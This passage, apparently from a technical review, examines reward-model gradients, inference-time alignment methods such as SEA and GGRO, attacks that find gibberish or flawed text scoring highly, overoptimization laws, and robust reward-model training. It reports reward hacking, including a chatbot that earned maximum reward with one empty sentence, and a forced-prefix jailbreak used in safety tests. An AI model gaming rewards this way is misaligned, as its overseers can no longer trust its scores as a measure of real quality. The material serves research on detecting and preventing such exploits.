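| 4 | 6.66 | 4.30 | 4.82 | 3.96 | 8.05 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 6.79 | 4.31 | 4.61 | 3.96 | 7.94 | 4.03 |

Only RM-Bench shows a consistent drop at the fifth step, of 0.08 to 0.10 points with each reward model. The average reward on RM-Bench also fell, which overoptimization would not explain. The fifth step may have gone too far for the gradient to remain accurate.

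The reward rose steadily on all three benchmarks from one step to four, but the judge's grade barely changed. On JudgeBench, the grade was the same after four steps as after one, although the reward had risen by half a point. The extra steps seem to have mostly increased the reward rather than the quality of the text. The experiment stopped at five steps, so it does not show how far quality would eventually decline.

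TESS 2 gives a clearer example of overoptimization. When Tae and colleagues greatly increased the guidance weight, the model wrote text consisting mostly of dashes, which still received a high reward. The factor qₖ did not prevent this, because each step makes the favoured tokens more probable and so strengthens the next update toward them.

### Langevin updates of a whole response

Most chatbots write one token at a time and do not revise earlier ones. SEA, from Yuan and colleagues, lets such a model write a complete response and then adjusts the logits at every position together. It runs Langevin sampling on the combined gradient described earlier and, like APS, uses a straight-through estimator. By default, it runs four copies of this process in parallel.

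SEA also has two safeguards against unreadable text. At each position, it considers only the tokens that the language model ranks highest (the top 10 for safety and truthfulness tasks). This restriction matters because SEA uses the Adam optimizer, which enlarges small gradients and so largely removes the protection from the factor qₖ. At the end, the language model rewrites the result to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences.

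Yuan and colleagues compared SEA with best-of-64 on several small Llama models. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems:

| Test and model | Measure | One response | Best-of-64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 1B base | Harmful responses | 66.0% | 43.9% | 5.6% |
| AdvBench, 8B base | Harmful responses | 14.4% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| TruthfulQA, 1B base | Truthful answers | 59% | 78% | 78% |
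| TruthfulQA, 1B instruct | Truthful answers | 72% | 77% | 89% |
| GSM8K, 1B instruct | Correct answers | 32% | 57% | 58% |
| MATH, 1B instruct | Correct answers | 27.5% | 16% | 32% |

The reward gradient accounts for only part of the large gains on AdvBench. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and kept everything else, the 1B base model's rate of harmful responses still fell from 66.0% to 19.6%, about three quarters of the full reduction. They attribute this drop to the random exploration of Langevin sampling. The final rewriting step may also have helped, since a model asked to rewrite a damaged answer could easily produce a less harmful one, but no experiment left that step out.

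On TruthfulQA, removing the reward gradient lowered the share of truthful answers from 78% to 70% with four copies of the process, but raised it from 69% to 72% with one copy. These shares come from 100 questions, so the gradient's effect on truthfulness is uncertain.

The MATH baseline also looks too weak. The best of eight responses averaged a reward of 4.84, while single responses averaged 6.19. Picking the best of eight cannot lower the average reward if both methods sample the same way, so the best-of-n responses probably came from noisier sampling. Part of SEA's lead over best-of-64 on MATH may come from that difference.

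Yuan and colleagues tested for reward hacking by asking other language models to compare responses. With GPT-4o as the judge, SEA had a win rate of 90.5% and best-of-64 had a win rate of 73.0%. They report that SEA reached this win rate while diverging from the reference model about as much as best-of-128 did. However, the divergences they list for best-of-n equal a standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so they may not be measurements and may not be directly comparable with SEA's.

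On the 8B model, SEA with four copies and ten steps each took 5.8 seconds per response and left 4.0% of responses harmful, while best-of-64 took 7.3 seconds and left 8.9% harmful. SEA needed about 70% more memory.

### A less favourable rerun

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, reran SEA as a baseline for their own method, GGRO. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the safety test, they forced each answer to a harmful request to begin with "Sure, I can help with that", which often gets a model to comply.

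| Measure | Unguided | SEA | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 42.2% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests (lower is better) | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Helpfulness, graded 1 to 10 by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 7.34 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 84.0% | 87.8% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | 44.1% | 49.9% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

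SEA did better than the unguided model on four of the five measures but scored lower on helpfulness, and best-of-64 beat SEA on all five. On a 3B model, with the reward model that Yuan and colleagues used, SEA also lowered accuracy, from 80.0% to 76.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 39.5% to 30.7% on MMLU-Pro.

Lin and Zhang attribute this to incoherent text, and the language model's ability limits how well the final rewriting can repair it. Some of Yuan and colleagues' own examples support this explanation. In one, SEA's answer describes the Higgs boson as "the fundamental particle predicted but [sic] the Standard Model".

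The two evaluations also used models that favour different methods. Many of Yuan and colleagues' tests used weak models that rarely produce a good response, so drawing more samples helps little. Lin and Zhang used models with full chat training, which give best-of-64 good responses to choose from. This difference doesn't fully explain the results, because SEA also did well on the 1B instruct model in Yuan and colleagues' study. Each team found its own method best overall, and nobody without a stake in either has compared them.

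### Letting the gradient choose single tokens

In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025), Pynadath and Zhang had already moved away from adjusting logits directly, arguing that small steps in a continuous space change too few tokens. In each round of their method, the gradient of a constraint, such as a sentiment classifier's score, proposes a guide token for each position. The language model then rewrites the response from the beginning, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from the guide token at that position. After several rounds, the method returns the version that best satisfies the constraint. The guide tokens don't need to form a readable sentence, because the language model writes the actual text.

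GGRO uses a reward model as the constraint and intervenes at only a few positions:

1. The language model writes until the entropy of its next token exceeds a threshold. This divides the response into short segments, each of which starts at a point where the model was undecided.
2. The reward model scores the text, and its gradient at the segment's first token picks a replacement, called a nudging token.
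3. The language model continues from the nudging token to the next uncertain position.
4. After up to eight such attempts, GGRO keeps the segment with the highest reward and moves on.

At the threshold used for safety tests, nudging tokens made up about 10% of the response, and the language model wrote the rest. The method keeps or rejects text based on the reward model's actual score, so a bad gradient estimate only wastes an attempt. The reward model has to score incomplete responses, although it was trained on complete ones. Lin and Zhang cite earlier work in which the scores of segments ending at uncertain positions agreed well with those of finished responses.

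GGRO clearly beat best-of-64 on the attacks, but it also refused some harmless requests, such as one for Minnie Mouse's home address. Its lead in helpfulness was negligible: when Gemini compared 150 pairs of responses, GGRO won 45.3% and lost 44.7%, a difference of one pair. GGRO took about 72% less time than best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro, where it inserted fewer tokens, but about 26% more time on the helpfulness prompts.

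Lin and Zhang also conclude that GGRO is less prone to reward hacking. On MMLU-Pro, best-of-n became less accurate as n grew, even though the reward kept rising, while GGRO became more accurate as it made more attempts per segment. But GGRO's reward levelled off, so it may have avoided the decline because it optimized the reward less, not because it used the gradient.

### Two sign problems

As printed, GGRO's formulas select the wrong tokens. Pynadath and Zhang define a function f that is higher when the text better satisfies the constraint, and they use its gradient to favour tokens that should increase f. Lin and Zhang reuse the formula but set f = −R, where R is the reward. Each candidate token k then gets a weight proportional to exp(−∂R/∂k), where ∂R/∂k is the reward's derivative with respect to choosing k. A token with a derivative of +2 gets a weight of 0.14, and one with −1 gets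 2.7. GGRO takes the token with the largest weight, so to first order it would choose the one that lowers the reward most.

SEA's printed update is also inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues define E as the reference log-probability plus a multiple of the reward, and state that the ideal distribution is proportional to exp(E). The update should therefore increase E, but the formula subtracts E's gradient. In their experiments the reward rose, and it rose less when they removed the reward term, so their code almost certainly used the correct sign.

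GGRO's results are harder to interpret in this way, because keeping the best of several segments raises the reward whichever tokens the gradient proposes. Lin and Zhang found that even before selection, GGRO's segments had higher rewards on average than segments sampled from the language model. That suggests the sign is correct, but their algorithm continues each segment with the most probable tokens, which alone might score better than random sampling. Both teams have published their code, so readers can check which sign GGRO uses before using it as evidence about the direction of reward gradients.

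### What the gradient adds to GGRO

To measure the gradient's contribution, Lin and Zhang replaced the nudged segments with segments sampled directly from the language model, and still selected among segments by reward. They also tried sampling nudging tokens in proportion to their weights instead of always taking the top one.

| Version | Successful attacks | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
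| Full GGRO | 26.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% |
| Nudging tokens drawn at random by weight | 29.7% | 89.0% | 53.3% |
| No gradient | 38.0% | 93.0% | 52.9% |

The gradient adds only about two correct answers on each of the two knowledge tests, ARC-Challenge (100 questions) and MMLU-Pro (210 questions). With 210 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Testing both versions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise than that, but probably not precise enough to detect a difference of one point.

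The much larger difference of 12 points on attacks could have a simpler cause. A model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it, but almost any unexpected token might interrupt it. The reward model would then select a segment in which the language model had abandoned the harmful answer. The second row of the table fits this explanation. Lin and Zhang report that drawing tokens at random often produced incoherent ones, yet this version achieved more than two thirds of the reduction. On ARC-Challenge, where interrupting the answer doesn't have this benefit, it did worse than using no gradient.

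Lin and Zhang's description of GGRO also leaves unclear how much the language model influences the choice of nudging token. They say they consider only the 25 tokens with the largest gradient-based weights and then take the top one. That shortlist could not change the result, because the top token would be the same without it, yet they describe its length as a compromise between two problems. If the shortlist actually came from the language model, the model's filtering of implausible tokens would account for some of GGRO's success.

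Three additional controls would separate these explanations. Each would keep GGRO's insertion positions, continuation and selection the same but insert a different token: a random plausible one, the language model's second choice, or the one the gradient ranks last. Lin and Zhang tried none of these. If the token ranked last worked as well as the one GGRO normally inserts, the benefit would come from interrupting the model and selecting by reward, not from the gradient's direction.

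## Searching for text that reward models wrongly score highly

Researchers who study flaws in reward models search for bad text that scores highly. Some searches follow the input gradient at every step, while others use only the model's scores. If a gradient-guided search ends in nonsense, the gradient may be partly responsible. A search that uses only scores can show that highly scored nonsense exists and that an optimizer can reach it, but not that the gradient at an ordinary response points toward it.

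### One search with three kinds of edit

The cleanest comparison is still the matched search by Tamber and colleagues, which edited 300 rejected responses, three for each of 100 prompts, until they outscored the chosen ones. Against the standard reward model, gradient-guided swaps did little better than random string edits and needed about twice as many edits as swaps proposed by a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context.

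Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, and on two kinds of model that search engines use. A retriever finds passages by comparing their vectors with the query's, and a reranker reads each passage together with the query. Against these two, an attack succeeds when an irrelevant passage ranks first. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of edits:

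| Model attacked | Random string edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, 110M | 99.7%, 63 | 100%, 16 | 100%, 34 |
| Reranker, 0.6B | 94.2%, 122 | 97.9%, 62 | 93.8%, 88 |
| Standard reward model, 3B | 93.3%, 98 | 95.3%, 94 | 99.3%, 49 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0%, 198 | 86.3%, 230 | 95.0%, 111 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3%, 347 | 68.3%, 308 | 89.7%, 180 |
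| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0%, 215 | 88.0%, 166 | 93.7%, 118 |

The averages count each failed search as 512 edits, the limit. Successful searches against the standard reward model averaged about 73 gradient-guided swaps, 68 random string edits or 45 language-model swaps. Gradient-guided swaps therefore have a slightly lower overall average than random edits only because they fail less often.

The gradient was much more useful against the search-engine models than against the reward models. Gradient-guided search needed about a quarter as many edits as random changes against the retriever and half as many against the reranker. Against the four reward models, it ranged from 23% fewer edits to 16% more. One likely reason is that a few words can make a passage look relevant to a query, while no short list of words makes a response good in general. For a query about caffeine, for example, the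 gradient-guided search filled a passage about trees with fragments related to drugs and coffee. The models also differ in size and design, so the task may not be the only cause.

Language-model swaps needed the fewest edits on every reward model in the table. Gradient-guided swaps should have needed the fewest if the gradient reliably identified the swaps that a reward model overrates most. The gradient's first-order estimate of the change in score may be too inaccurate over the distance between two tokens to guide the search well, even toward adversarial text. The language model's proposals also keep the text closer to the reward model's training data, where a new word is more likely to change both the meaning and the score.

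This advantage makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the edited responses may deserve a higher score. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some language-model swaps may be valid in context. In one example, the rejected response explained how to build a generator of racial slurs, and the attacks could change only the last few steps. The language-model swaps turned part of the ending into warnings that such content is dangerous and illegal. The response still contained most of the instructions and should not have outscored a refusal, but the warnings may have made it slightly better.

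The same example took 195 language-model swaps, 371 gradient-guided swaps and 4,295 random string edits, so the gradient can help more in a difficult case than the averages suggest. The gradient-guided swaps produced mostly nonsense, as Tamber and colleagues found they did in general. But random string edits also produced nonsense, and neither search penalised unreadable text. The comparison therefore can't show whether the gradient led toward nonsense or the search merely allowed it.

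More preference data may make these flaws harder to find. Both 3B reward models started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the gradient-guided search needed 308 edits against the Skywork model, which was trained on more preference data, and 94 against the standard one. Model size had no consistent effect, since the 8B Skywork model was easier to attack than the 3B one.

### Adding optimized tokens to wrong solutions

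Editing a rejected response can improve it, but adding a few words after a wrong solution to a mathematics problem does not correct it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used this fact to test process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and searched for a single sequence of tokens that would raise their average reward when added to each.

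Their search relies on the gradient more heavily than a search over swaps. It represents each added token as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and takes 1,000 gradient steps on those probabilities. A penalty on entropy gradually pushes each distribution toward a single real token. Tiwari and colleagues then added the tokens to eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition. With 100 tokens, the average rewards were:

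| Process reward model | Original solutions | With added tokens | New solutions | With added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The sequences that wrongly raised the 1.5B model's scores consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". They tripled the reward of solutions not used in the search, while random tokens in the same positions generally scored low. This is the most direct evidence that a text reward model's gradient can lead to an adversarial feature, because the added words plainly did not correct the solutions. Even a single optimized vector that matched no real token raised this model's reward substantially.

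The evidence is narrow, though, because the search used only eight solutions and the large effect appeared in only one small model. With the 7B Skywork model, rewards on new solutions rose by at most 0.07. With the Qwen model, a search meant to raise the reward lowered it, even on the solutions used for the optimization. The paper's introduction says that optimized tokens push rewards above 0.9, but this is true only of the 1.5B model.

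Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to how they combined its step scores. The reward for a solution was the lowest score among its steps, so raising one step's score does not help if another step's score falls. This also limits the gradient, which depends only on the step that currently has the lowest score. The tokens also had to go before the solution, where they could disrupt the scoring of every step.

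The Qwen model resisted the gradient but was still unsafe to optimize against. When Tiwari and colleagues used it to train a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The chatbot had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error for the reward model to penalize. It is also fluent, so a readability penalty would not have prevented the failure.

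Reinforcement learning against the 1.5B Skywork model raised the reward from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model rephrase the trained chatbot's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. On these problems, training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, because the reward model may overrate some wrong arguments regardless of their wording.

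### Scoring every possible one-token answer

When a response is only one token long, no search is needed because a reward model can score every possible response. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten reward models, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including parts of words, emoji and fragments of code. The results show which token a perfect one-token optimizer would choose, regardless of where the gradient points.

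A text optimizer would mostly choose sensible words. A 2B model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity" and "wonder", and a 3B model from the same developer preferred "freedom" and "life". Grammar mattered less than meaning, and the 2B model scored "miraculous" above "miracle". The 3B model gave its lowest scores to fragments of code and words for gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses used for training. An optimizer could then raise the score by avoiding any mention of these groups.

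After controlling for how positive each word was, more common words also scored significantly higher in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and in eight for the question about the worst thing ever. The reward models may have inherited this bias from the language models they were built on.

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people. On the website EloEverything, visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The researchers had the reward models score about 7,500 of these items as answers to a similar question. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.55 between pairs of reward models, but only 0.29 between reward models and people. The website's visitors are not representative, and they see pictures that the models don't. Even so, the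 gap is a reason not to treat agreement between reward models as a sign of quality, because reward models share some preferences that people don't.

The models still disagreed about individual items. Five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first, while one put "Sports bra" first.

Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for longer answers that the 2B model scored highly. On the "greatest" question, the best three-token answer it found scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. Much of the increase may have come from formatting, since the longer answers combined similar words with bold formatting marks. When the question no longer asked for one word, the search found strings of about 20 tokens that scored above 9. They mixed relevant words with praise, emoji and formatting marks, and many were ungrammatical. Some described the question as a matter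 of opinion, which scored well whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing ever.

Like the prompts that gradient search finds for language models, these strings have relevant vocabulary but poor syntax. This suggests that the gradient pointed partly toward the topic, which is useful, and partly toward decoration, which is adversarial. But the searches used a single small model and had no gradient-free baseline, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributed.

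### An attacker that exploits disagreement

A search can also train a language model to write the bad text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with reinforcement learning in a method called Adv-RM. It uses the scores of two reward models but never differentiates either with respect to the text. Write R₁ for the score from the target, R₂ for the score from the second model and T for the average target score of ordinary responses to the prompt. If R₁ exceeds T, the attacker's reward is

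R₁ − λ · R₂,

with λ at around 10. Responses that don't exceed T receive a much lower reward. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary responses. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21, while one that scores 3 and 1 earns −7. The attacker therefore learns to write text that the target finds slightly better than average and the second model finds terrible.

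The search moves toward bad text mainly because of the second model. In a test with a larger reward model as the judge, 92.9% of attacks succeeded by a strict standard, compared with only 16.4% when the two scores had equal weight.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. Four people, who did not know which method had produced each response, compared it with another response to the same prompt. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred one response and the judge preferred the other. For comparison, the researchers also trained a chatbot on each target's score alone, continuing for three times as many steps as gave the best results:

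| Reward model | Flaw that Adv-RM found | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Prolonged ordinary training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27B | Rewards repetition of the prompt | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Tolerates nonsense in the middle of a long response | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | Rewards text without punctuation | 79% | 82% | 18% |

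Automatic evaluation can miss attacks that people identify. For the 70B reward model, people identified 83% of the attacks, but Llama 405B identified only 24%. The reward model and this judge both come from the Llama 3 family, so they may share the same weakness. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, agreed with people more often, at 71%.

The last column is informative about ordinary optimization. Bukharin and colleagues report that chatbots trained for too long often wrote "high-quality responses with only minor quirks", such as excessive formatting, and that these were not necessarily worse than the original chatbot's responses. In a different attack, the researchers replaced words with synonyms and kept the best-scoring of 100 versions. Human judges counted this attack as successful about as often as the prolonged training, at 13% to 20%. Some of these successes probably reflect ordinary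 disagreement between people and reward models. The reward models thus had severe flaws that an attacker could find but that prolonged training on their scores mostly missed.

Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. They transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. Adv-RM's design makes this likely, because it rewards text that a second model scores low. Adv-RM can find flaws specific to one network, as Nakkiran's attacks on image classifiers did, but it will miss any flaw that both models share.

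Disagreement between the two models was related to quality mainly among Adv-RM's responses, where its correlation with the larger reward model's score was −0.70. Among ordinary responses, the correlation was only −0.05. A large disagreement can therefore help flag bad text, but small differences are little help in judging which of two normal responses is better.

### High-scoring gibberish without a gradient

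Adv-RM's attacker still writes mostly readable text, because it starts as an ordinary chatbot. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with a method called TOMPA. An attacking language model writes a response, and a fixed rule replaces each token with a different one. In one version, the rule is a random shuffle of the vocabulary, so every "the" might become "Tuesday" and every comma a fragment of code. The reward model scores the resulting text, and reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model to raise that score.

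In the other version, the attacking model has a different vocabulary from the reward model. TOMPA takes the numbers that identify the attacker's tokens and looks them up in the reward model's vocabulary, which also turns the text into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. Their main target, an 8B model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models rank responses. They also attacked a version built on Qwen3:

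| Text | Llama-based model: mean reward | Above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: mean reward | Above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The high-scoring text consists of repeated strings, code and fragments of many languages. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the text contained no story but still outscored GPT-5's answer. Random tokens scored poorly. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18.15 and beat GPT-5's answer only 1.1% of the time. The reward models therefore don't favour gibberish in general, and the high scores came from particular patterns that the attacker learned.

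TOMPA used no input gradient; its reinforcement learning needed only the score of each finished text. The results show that an optimizer can reach highly scored regions of gibberish, but not that the gradient at an ordinary response points toward them. The attacker also started from gibberish rather than a normal answer. To test where the gradient points, researchers could start from normal answers, follow the gradient and check whether the text approaches the gibberish TOMPA found.

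One result suggests that the path to these high scores may not be smooth. Zhang and colleagues scored the mismatched-vocabulary responses after cutting them at different lengths. The first 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged over +30. Training had rewarded only complete responses, and reward models usually compute the score at the final token, so the ending may matter most. In one example, the text repeated the names of special tokens that the tokenizer reserves for future use. If the reward model reads these as special tokens, the attack may partly exploit embeddings that were barely trained.

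Zhang and colleagues also switched off the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which would normally make such text hard to reach. The gibberish scores about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. If the reference model gives each of the gibberish's 2,048 tokens a probability 100 times lower than a token of normal prose, the penalty is β × 2,048 × log 100, or about 9,400β. The gibberish would then still score higher after the penalty only if β is below about 0.003. Repetition would weaken the penalty, because a language model assigns a higher probability to a string that has already appeared many times.

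### Overoptimization laws

Quality can also decline when an optimizer selects only from text that a language model would normally write. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard study. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the training data for other reward models. Gao and colleagues then optimized responses against those models. As the responses diverged from the reference model, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then fell. They also varied the amount of preference data but did not find an equally clear law for its effect.

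Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a law. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The training data contain M comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that optimization can raise the average true reward by at most

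σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K follows from an inequality that holds for every positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The other part comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The highest of N draws from the bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so choosing the best response in the data gains at most that much on average.

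The useful amount of optimization therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. If M is 300,000 and p is 0.001, log(pM) is about 5.7, a divergence that best-of-n reaches at n ≈ 800. Optimizing further could not add much true reward and might reduce it. However, the formula is only an upper limit and does not predict how quickly quality falls. It also assumes that a comparison gives no information about any other response, whereas real reward models generalize.

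To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), with a 70B reward model as the gold standard. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which the gold reward of best-of-n peaked. For the smallest model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger models. √log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which suggests that collecting more data raises the peak slowly.

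None of these experiments used the input gradient. Aouad and colleagues selected among finished responses or gave high-scoring ones more weight, so an imperfect score is enough to limit useful optimization. The σ√(2K) limit would also apply to gradient-based methods if true rewards were normally distributed under the reference model. At K = 8, roughly the divergence of best-of-8,192, no method could gain more than four standard deviations of true reward. Gradient steps can increase K much faster than sampling, but they cannot raise the limit at a given K.

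## Making reward models robust, and whether their gradients become readable

Robust training might make a reward model harder to exploit, so that a search has to make more edits to get a high score for bad text. It might also turn the input gradient toward changes that readers would welcome, as adversarial training seems to do for image classifiers. Evidence for the first effect is not evidence for the second, because a reward model that gave nearly the same score to every small variation of a text would be hard to exploit, but a writer couldn't use its gradient to see what to improve.

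### Training against several kinds of edit

Tamber and colleagues trained versions of their 3B reward model against different kinds of altered text. Three of their methods share a penalty. For each response y in the training data, the method makes one altered copy y′ with a random string edit, a gradient-guided token swap or an inserted sentence from an unrelated text. It then adds to the loss

w · max(0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y))²,

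where w sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless the altered copy outscores the original. A gain of 0.5 points costs 0.25w and a gain of 2 points costs 4w, so training works hardest on the largest gains.

A fourth method perturbs the token embeddings. It starts from a small random displacement, takes one gradient step in the direction that most increases the preference loss, and keeps the result within a fixed radius. The model then trains on both the original and the displaced embeddings. A fifth method trains the model to score a response and its paraphrase similarly. Combined training uses the first four methods together.

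The table gives each attack's success rate and average number of edits, counting failed searches as 512 edits. An inserted sentence succeeds if it raises the score of a good response.

| Training | Random string edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3%, 98 | 95.3%, 94 | 99.3%, 49 | 2.33% | 63.3% |
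| String edits | 67.0%, 256 | 88.0%, 176 | 96.0%, 71 | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7%, 226 | 68.3%, 258 | 97.0%, 76 | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0%, 148 | 92.7%, 123 | 98.0%, 66 | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0%, 163 | 92.0%, 142 | 97.7%, 74 | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7%, 128 | 94.0%, 118 | 98.7%, 61 | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7%, 276 | 64.7%, 272 | 97.0%, 83 | 0.03% | 62.9% |

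Combined training cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7% and nearly tripled the average number of edits. Part of that increase comes from counting each failed search as 512 edits, but the number of edits in successful searches also rose, from about 73 to about 141. Preference accuracy barely fell.

Swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time, but successful searches needed about 70 edits instead of 45. Some of those swaps probably improve the response, so even a perfect reward model would not resist all of them.

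Perturbing the embeddings protected less well against gradient-guided swaps than training on random typos and deleted words did. One likely reason is that the perturbations stay close to each token's embedding, while a swap replaces the token with a different one.

### Chatbots trained on the robust reward models

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against an 8B reward model, using either the standard version or one with combined training. They used two strengths of the Kullback–Leibler penalty, β. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts:

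| Chatbot's reward model | Compared with | β | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Chatbot from standard reward model | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Robust | Chatbot from standard reward model | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| Robust | Original Llama | 0.01 | 57.5% | 4.1% | 38.4% |
| Robust | Original Llama | 0.02 | 55.4% | 7.2% | 37.4% |
| Standard | Original Llama | 0.01 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 39.2% |
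| Standard | Original Llama | 0.02 | 52.5% | 7.3% | 40.3% |

The robust reward model gave a small but statistically significant advantage over the standard one, which already produced most of the improvement over the original Llama. Chatbots trained with the robust version also stayed closer to the reference model. The scale of the rewards probably does not explain this, because the researchers normalized them first.

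Staying closer to the original Llama does not fully explain the better answers. Doubling β also keeps a chatbot closer, but with the standard reward model it cut the lead over the original Llama from 16 points to 12. With the robust reward model, the lead was 19 points at the lower β and 18 at the higher one. The robust model seems to have rewarded better changes, though this comparison relied on Gemini's judgments, not human raters.

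Stronger adversarial training made the reward model slightly worse than the standard one at predicting held-out preferences, but chatbots trained with it did about as well as those trained with the medium-strength version in the table. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore does not fully predict how well it holds up when a chatbot is optimized against it.

### Training on an attacker's discoveries

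Single edits cover only a small part of what a chatbot might discover during training. Bukharin and colleagues took about 1,000 responses written by their trained attacking model, Adv-RM, and paired them with ordinary responses of above-average reward. They labelled the attack in each pair as the rejected response and trained a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged data. They then repeated the process against the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

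Bukharin and colleagues labeled the attacks without human annotators. They kept an attack only if the target model scored it above an average response and the two reward models disagreed about it unusually strongly. Attacks that met both conditions were very likely to be bad responses. Because the method relies on disagreement, it doesn't correct flaws that both models share.

Chatbots trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. In a synthetic test that used a larger reward model as the standard of quality, peak quality rose only a little. The main benefit was to delay or prevent the decline after the peak. The new reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for the conventional one.

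Only automatic judges evaluated the chatbots in this experiment. One of them, Llama 405B, had missed many attacks on the 70B reward model, so it might also have missed some exploits in the trained chatbots. The method uses about three times as much computing as conventional training, 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the chatbot worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacks being too similar.

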